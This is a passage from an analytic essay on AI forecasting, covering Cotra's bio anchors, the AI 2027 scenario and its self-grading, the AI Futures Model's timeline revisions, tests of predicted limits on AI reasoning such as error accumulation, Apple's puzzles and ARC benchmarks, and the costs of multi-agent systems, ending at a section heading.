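| Computation required with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Year reached if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Year reached if they improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 25% | 2029 | 2026 |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 50% | 2038 | 2032 |
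| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 25% | 2047 | 2037 |

With slow algorithmic progress, there is a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 75% chance by 2038, and the median is 2038. Faster algorithmic progress alone brings the median forward to 2032.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later data put the rate at 200%, which means tripling every year. Her 2020 forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. She left out companies' tendency to train their models for longer, but her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's data show effective computation growing 10.7-fold a year. In a simplified version of her model, a median of 2050 would require growth of only 2.5-fold a year.

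Cotra relied mainly on research by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks. AlexNet's task was easy, with little room left for improvement, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part than on any other and expected many readers to change it.

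Nobody yet knows how much computation AGI requires. According to Astral Codex Ten, the guesses based on biology fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, but this is an impression that nobody can check until AGI arrives.

Many people who follow AI closely now think Cotra's median in the early 2050s is late. Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson added to the model the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043, and Astral Codex Ten considers even that a little late. But the later date isn't a fringe view, since the median expert on the LEAP panel still expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century.

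Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* used similar arithmetic and reached a much earlier date. He assumed that effective computation would grow roughly tenfold a year, with half of that growth (on a log scale) coming from algorithms, and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His growth rate is very close to Epoch AI's 10.7, but both figures come largely from the same years, which weakens the match as evidence of his foresight. His conclusion also depends on how much growth AGI requires.

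### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a five-year forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it remarkably accurate, though the blog's author helped write its sequel, AI 2027, and isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI victory over humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in 2022. He also predicted an increase in AI propaganda, which had not appeared by 2025.

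The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, which follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and the improved AI then speeds up research further. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond the best humans, by early 2028.

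In the scenario, AI copies running in parallel do much of the work. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coding agent, which the scenario equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without them, because coding is only part of research and the company lacks the computing power to run every experiment the copies could write.

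Some critics think a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that better algorithms account for about half of all AI scaling since 2020. If so, making algorithmic progress ten times as fast would make AI improve five times as fast overall, even with no growth in computing power. This answers the claim that progress would stop, but it assumes that researchers can keep finding better algorithms without many more experiments.

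### How the authors graded their scenario

The group reported in February 2026 that overall progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, but individual results varied widely. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI 2027 expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, which is 0.19 times the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

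The grade for coding time horizons depends on which forecast is being graded. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the group's published graph, which contained a mistake. The group disclosed both numbers. The 0.66 figure seems fairer as a grade for the published forecast, since readers saw the faulty curve, but the 1.04 figure is more useful for judging the model.

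The overall ratio of 0.65 can be turned into a date by applying it to the scenario's timeline. AI 2027 places its intelligence explosion in 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

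A later note on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raised the figure to about 75% as of July 2026, based on a preliminary analysis. Stretching the timeline in the same way then gives August 2027 to late 2028. The August estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged. By then the calculation no longer included some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench progress had fallen far short. Dropping them may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

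The qualitative predictions did better. AI 2027 expected personal-assistant agents to struggle to find users in 2025 while coding agents began to change programming, and the authors reasonably count both as correct. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but they estimate the real lead was zero to two months. Some of the correct predictions were easy. The authors acknowledge that the description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true at publication. One reader objected that the scenario predicted frequent model updates without defining "frequently". The section on mid-2026 did worse. By August the authors had seen no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the story.

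People outside the group have also graded the scenario, but less systematically. A reader who had reviewed it in November 2025 put the pace at 75% to 80%, but only after seeing the official figure. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. By the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, a better sign of practical value, had since overtaken the forecast.

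The reply only partly answers the objection, since the intelligence explosion depends on faster research and AI companies could earn a lot of money without speeding up research. The authors explain the 17% partly by a change in their baseline, because they now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they assumed when they wrote the scenario.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the models behind the scenario with a single model that works in stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more coding until it reaches the "automated coder" milestone, when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

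Research judgement, called "research taste" in the model, matters next. A company has enough computing power for only a limited number of experiments, so it gains a lot from choosing good ones. When AI is good enough at this and at the rest of the work, it counts as a "superhuman AI researcher" in the model, which means a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. In the model's last stage, better research produces better AI, which does still better research. This leads to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and then to superintelligence.

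The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. An important reason was its lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

The original version used time horizons to decide when AI would be good enough to automate coding, but nobody knows what horizon that requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one of which uses revenue. They prefer the other, which uses coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

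months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
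|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 (upper end of a METR study) | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 (survey of Anthropic staff) | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 (the full model's median) | September 2028 |

The result changes by 20 months depending on which estimate of today's uplift one accepts, even though today's uplift is a fact about the present rather than a forecast. METR considers its own range, 1.04 to 1.2, too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their speed-up. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement, though a sensible compromise between the sources.

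All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, but the group concedes that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views. Since the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams.

### The medians move later, then earlier

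Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when he began writing AI 2027 and 2028 when the group published it. The table tracks his forecasts and those of Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record. The milestones differ, so only the three middle rows are directly comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
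| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The press treated the December 2025 model as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a Guardian story, says in its headline that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before.

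Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded with a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They blamed common misunderstandings and changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's. The scenario had followed Kokotajlo's timeline, so part of the difference between its dates and the website's previous default dates came from disagreement between the two forecasters. Kokotajlo's own dates had moved later, but by less than the headlines suggested.

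In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new measurements as one reason. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Assuming simple exponential growth, the lower requirement saves 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months of a total shift of about a year and a half. A large part of the revision therefore came from his changed opinion of what an automated coder would need.

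The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which would put progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

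If half of progress comes from algorithms and growth in computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress has to become 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. AI 2027 had expected algorithmic progress to be 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. On these numbers, the speed-up of research went from the scenario's worst category to ahead of schedule within nine months. Either AI's contribution really jumped, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

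The conclusion was checked in several ways. Extending recent trends in a straight line or an exponential mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Another check used many runs of the existing model, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 gave a later date, because it implied slower growth.

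Many of these checks depend on the METR report or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own work, so they aren't independent. METR's range for the total speed-up was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, as METR estimated, AI's contribution could be from 1.2 to 2.6 times. At the low end, progress would be close to what the authors already expected.

### Good updating or a weak model

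Frequent revision can be reasonable. A forecaster who learned in 2026 that the time horizon was doubling every four months, but kept a date based on 5.5 months, would be ignoring evidence. But the direction of revisions shouldn't be predictable. If Kokotajlo had known in January that by April he would choose an earlier date, he should have chosen that date in January. His medians moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, which shows no constant bias, though a handful of revisions is weak evidence.

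The size of the changes matters too. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates correctly until the outcome is known, the squared changes in the forecast should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). Suppose the forecast goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20% and up to 60% again. The squared changes already total 0.48, three times the 0.16 expected for the whole period, which would suggest overreaction. This test needs probabilities, so it can't be run on median dates alone.

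The changes in Lifland's forecast fall well within his stated uncertainty. In August he put the 10th percentile for an automated coder at June 2027 and the 90th at October 2070. Asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast, an author replied for AI Futures Project that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that evidence for later dates could widen it.

The model itself did worse. Less than three months before the November update, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by that month at under 4%. If METR's central estimate is right, the model failed on the quantity that matters most for its later stages. The authors examined several explanations and reached no firm conclusion. Filtering the old model doesn't fix it, because all later predictions would then depend on the few runs with unusual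 settings.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that others are now overreacting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that a speed-up of at least 1.5 times had appeared in the documentation for a Claude model six weeks before the METR report. On that view, the forecasters' jump reflects which sources they trusted as much as it reflects new facts.

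Some of the instability comes from forecasters' judgements rather than the evidence. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster said their views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but withdrew the comparison after looking at the numbers again and added that their views weren't stable on reflection.

### A story and a median

AI 2027 reached a far larger audience than the models behind it. HotNews.ro reports that the US vice-president, JD Vance, referred to it in an interview and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as fiction. A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario contains 20 claims and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all of them come true is about 1%.

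Lifland accepts this. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely. The detail did make it possible to grade the scenario, which could not have been done with a vaguer one.

The title created a separate problem, because a reader who knew only the title and the story would have missed several public qualifications. The authors kept 2027 because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely, though his median had moved to 2028. Other team members had later medians, and *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as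 long as the other contributors did. When a critic argued in *My AI predictions for 2027* that progress would be slower, one of the scenario's authors replied that they all agreed timelines were longer than 2027.

The authors have also graded their own scenario, which gives them an interest in the result. They publish every numerical prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can replace the averaging method or restore predictions the authors dropped. The estimates of research uplift are harder to check because they rest on the authors' judgement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the broader complaint that the task lengths in AI 2027 far exceed what companies' own records show.

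The date in the November forecast is near, but the forecast may be hard to score. Its milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI, and no company is likely to face that choice. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If companies or governments slow it substantially, a miss in 2027 won't show whether the model was wrong.

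## Predicted limits of AI reasoning, and the tests of them

Timeline models assume that AI capabilities keep rising until AI can automate research. Some researchers expect progress to stall well before that, because they think current methods have a flaw that more training won't fix. This is also a forecast, and others can check it if the researchers name a task that AI will fail or a pattern its failures will follow.

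### Errors that accumulate

The best-known argument for a limit is a piece of arithmetic that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, presented in talks in 2023. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, then

chance that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

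If each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct about 90% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that developers couldn't fix this decline in accuracy without a major redesign.

Taken literally, the argument has failed. Models now write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering hard mathematics questions correctly, so they must be able to recover from some mistakes. METR's staff read 63 failed agent runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than earlier ones, which repeated actions that hadn't worked.

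A version about whole tasks is harder to dismiss. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success. If T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

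Setting this to 80% and taking logarithms gives the 80% horizon:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

An agent that completes each third of a task 80% of the time completes the whole task 0.8³ = 51% of the time. The ratio between the task lengths a model can complete 80% of the time and about 50% of the time should be the same for every model, which makes the prediction easy to test.

Under Ord's formula, halving the failure rate doubles every horizon, so the formula doesn't set a ceiling on what agents can do. Anyone who expects accumulating errors to stop progress must therefore claim that failure rates will stop falling, and longer horizons are evidence against that.

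### One failure rate or many

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%. He considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 implied by a constant failure rate. For Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original suite, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives horizons of 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

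Noise could explain part of the gap, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon began at 110 minutes. But METR had already reported in a 2025 paper that 80% horizons were generally a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. The misses are also all in the same direction, which is unlikely to be chance.

In February 2026 Ord concluded that he had probably been wrong about a constant failure rate, and that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. OpenAI's internal records seem to fit this. Its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. A constant failure rate would imply about 21% (0.46²) on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI estimated 35%.

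Another explanation keeps the failure rate constant within each task but lets it differ between tasks. In an invented example, an agent finds 40% of tasks hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60% easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. Averaged over all the tasks, its success rate falls to 80% at about 28 minutes and to 50% at about 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

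Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's fitted curve can't distinguish the two explanations when the ratio is a quarter or less. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish them. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind, because the agent has to work for two hours without failing either way. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks. The two-hour task should be easier if the failure rate declines during a task, and harder if it rises.

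Zhao found no model for which the two-hour task was clearly easier. For the five leading models in METR's older data, including Opus 4.5, that task was harder, which suggests that mistakes compound. The newer data are less clear, and none of the ten leading models showed a clear effect when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing. The test also relies on long tasks being like short ones continued, but they may contain work that is harder per minute. Zhao relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and checked it personally, so the proofs would benefit from an independent check.

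Researchers can avoid that assumption by making the same task longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs on computer-generated tasks. A constant chance of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. How quickly performance declined depended almost as much on the type of task as on the model, which makes the mixture explanation more plausible.

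The low ratio for Opus 4.5 is therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks. Errors could still accumulate steadily within each task, and the ratio is not evidence for or against a ceiling.

The dispute matters most for work that needs high reliability. Under Ord's original formula, a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR's curve, fitted to the same model's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about seven seconds. Both figures are calculated from the curves rather than measured. A forecast that uses the wrong curve could be wrong by years about when AI can work unsupervised.

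### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June, reported a more abrupt kind of failure. The researchers tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. A program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

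On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Many readers took these results as proof that the models only imitate reasoning.

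Accumulating errors would produce part of the collapse. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. A player who makes 99.9% of moves correctly would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% of the time with 10 and less than 2% of the time with 12. A small, steady error rate therefore looks like a sudden breakdown when success is plotted against the number of disks.

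The design also had faults, several of which Lawsen (2025) listed in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote with Claude, partly as a joke. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team counted these cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, models had to print every move, and some printed a note that they were stopping because the list would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote it correctly.

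These objections don't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves, far too few to reach its output limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with corrections. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model they tested solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. It still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they let it work in stages.

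In later work, models completed many more steps before failing. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a complete plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Older models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context, and making the models larger didn't fix this. Reasoning models didn't have the problem, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) described a system that solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a small model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers.

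The million-move result refutes the claim that errors must accumulate regardless of the system built around the model. It is not evidence that a single model can plan that far ahead, because the researchers supplied the strategy. The Apple results describe particular models in early 2025 better than they predict the limits of reasoning models in general.

### Benchmarks built to resist current methods

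Some researchers have tried to find the limits of AI by writing tests that its usual strengths wouldn't help with. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Chollet expected memorized knowledge to help little because every puzzle has its own rule, and for years he was right. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, four years later, scored about 5%.

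ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games without instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan. FrontierMath Tier 4 tests expert knowledge instead. Professional mathematicians wrote its research-level problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check.

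| Benchmark | Published | Early score | Later score | Months from publication to later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | single digits | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 6 |

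The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 99.9% for a set-up with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The first ARC benchmark has since saturated too: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the latest FrontierMath result, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark between the early and later FrontierMath scores, so they are for slightly different sets of problems.

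Each ARC benchmark lasted a shorter time than the one before. This trend is suggestive, but it rests on only three tests, and the effort put into them also grew. Few companies cared about ARC in 2020, but by 2026 the leading ones published their scores when they launched models.

Chollet argued that making language models bigger wouldn't be enough, and GPT-4o's 5% on his test supports him. Scores jumped with o3, a reasoning model. Many people had drawn a broader forecast from the test, that AI would stay bad at new puzzles. They were wrong because they treated a limit of one method as a limit of the field. Chollet has also proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, ARC-AGI-3 was evidence of a large gap between people and AI in March 2026 and of a much smaller one by September.

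Benchmarks may no longer be an adequate test of AI's mathematical ability. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium Problems. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Other mathematicians need to confirm the result, at least by checking that the formal statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof holds up, it will count heavily against the forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem within the year, though the human co-author could make the forecast harder to resolve.

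### Work that a computer can't mark

All these successes came on tasks where a program can check the result, whether that is a grid, a game, a numerical answer or a Lean proof. Developers can therefore train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which needs a clear signal of success. They can't easily do this when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. If this kind of training explains the recent progress, models should be much weaker at tasks without a clear signal.

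METR tested this in its November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, a collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) had also used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

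The results fit the prediction, but it is hard to tell how strongly they support it. Newsroom America gives no sample sizes, no margin for the philosophy result, and no indication of how METR's staff would have scored designs by people. Good evaluations are hard to invent, and if experienced researchers also produce a useful one only occasionally, a few AI failures are weak evidence for the prediction. The human ratings on the philosophy task are opinions, so a model could lose points for disagreeing with the raters even if it reasoned well.

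METR's verdicts also seem to conflict. It rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps a design can be competent without being one that METR would use. Models that improve this much in a year haven't reached a fixed limit. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

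These tasks are still better evidence of a present weakness than the older puzzles. A forecaster who expects the weakness to last could make that claim checkable by predicting, for example, that by the end of 2027 METR's staff will not have adopted any evaluation that an AI system designed on its own.

### What LeCun and Marcus predict

Apart from his arithmetic about tokens, LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that intelligent systems need an internal model of the world to predict the results of their actions and plan. He made part of this view testable in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, when he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. GPT-4 could answer such questions correctly in 2023.

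That was a clear but limited miss. LeCun's example had become famous by then, so discussions of it may have entered the training data, and describing a moving object is much easier than handling one. He also often points out that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without special training and that no robot can match this. Success at mathematics isn't evidence against that claim, but it could be refuted by building a household robot that matches the child.

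LeCun's conclusion is harder to test. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The prediction has no end date, and people disagree about what counts as a large language model or as human-level intelligence. Today's systems also learn from images, train by trial and error and use software tools, so if one reached human level, LeCun could reasonably say it was no longer just a language model.

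After METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the headline figure requires success only half the time and covers only software tasks. He predicted plenty of room for improvement at 80% reliability, and more at 95%. METR's figures support his prediction about 80%, since the model's horizon was about three hours at that level, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. But three hours was about twice the previous best at 80%, so low reliability is a reason to expect useful systems to arrive later, rather than not at all.

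Marcus also doubts that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. A similar task appears in a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The bet lists ten tasks, including understanding a new film or novel, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Marcus wins if a panel judges that AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. He receives $20,000 for charity if he wins and pays $2,000 if he loses. At those odds he gains on average unless AI's chance of success is above 91%, so he needed much less confidence than Brundage to take the bet.

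Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than to larger models. Researchers can test part of this by running the same model with and without its tools. He also sees the progress as vindicating "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. If he blames every failure on the language model and credits every success to its tools, no result could count against his view. He could avoid this by stating beforehand which tasks a model without tools will still fail on a given date.

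## Experiments comparing several agents with one

Voting among AI answers solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a single run would almost certainly have failed. Forecasts that firms will widely use multi-agent systems assume that several agents will also outperform one on ordinary work, at an acceptable price. A firm that can get the same result from one agent has little reason to pay for several, though some firms may want them for speed or to keep clients' data apart.

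### Votes, coordinators and peers

In the simplest arrangement, several agents do the same task separately and a program picks the majority answer. If three agents each have an independent 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than one agent alone. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct when most of the agents share them.

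A coordinator can divide the task among workers and combine their reports. Working in parallel saves time, and the coordinator can check each report before using it, but a mistake in the coordinator's plan affects every worker.

Peer agents have no coordinator and try to agree by exchanging messages over several rounds. They can catch one another's errors, but they can also talk one another out of a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this happening when agents estimated probabilities for a prediction market. On another market, agents working in sequence passed along weak evidence without checking it, and the group ended with a confident forecast.

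All this communication costs tokens. In an invented example, one agent answers a research question for 10,000 tokens and is right 35% of the time. A coordinator with three workers is right 63% of the time but uses far more:

| Step | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Coordinator plans the work | 2,000 |
| Three workers read the background (3,000 each) | 9,000 |
| Three workers do their research (7,000 each) | 21,000 |
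| Coordinator reads the reports and writes the answer | 6,500 |
| Total | 38,500 |

The single agent uses about 28,600 tokens per correct answer and the team about 61,100. At $10 per million tokens, each additional correct answer from the team costs about $1, so the team may still be worth using if, for example, each one saves an analyst an hour.

But the firm could also run the single agent three times, for 30,000 tokens. If the attempts are independent, at least one is right 73% of the time, which is more often than the team is right, and the three runs cost less. In a fair test, the single agent therefore gets the same budget as the team. The extra attempts only help, though, if someone can easily recognize the right answer.

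### Results on six kinds of task

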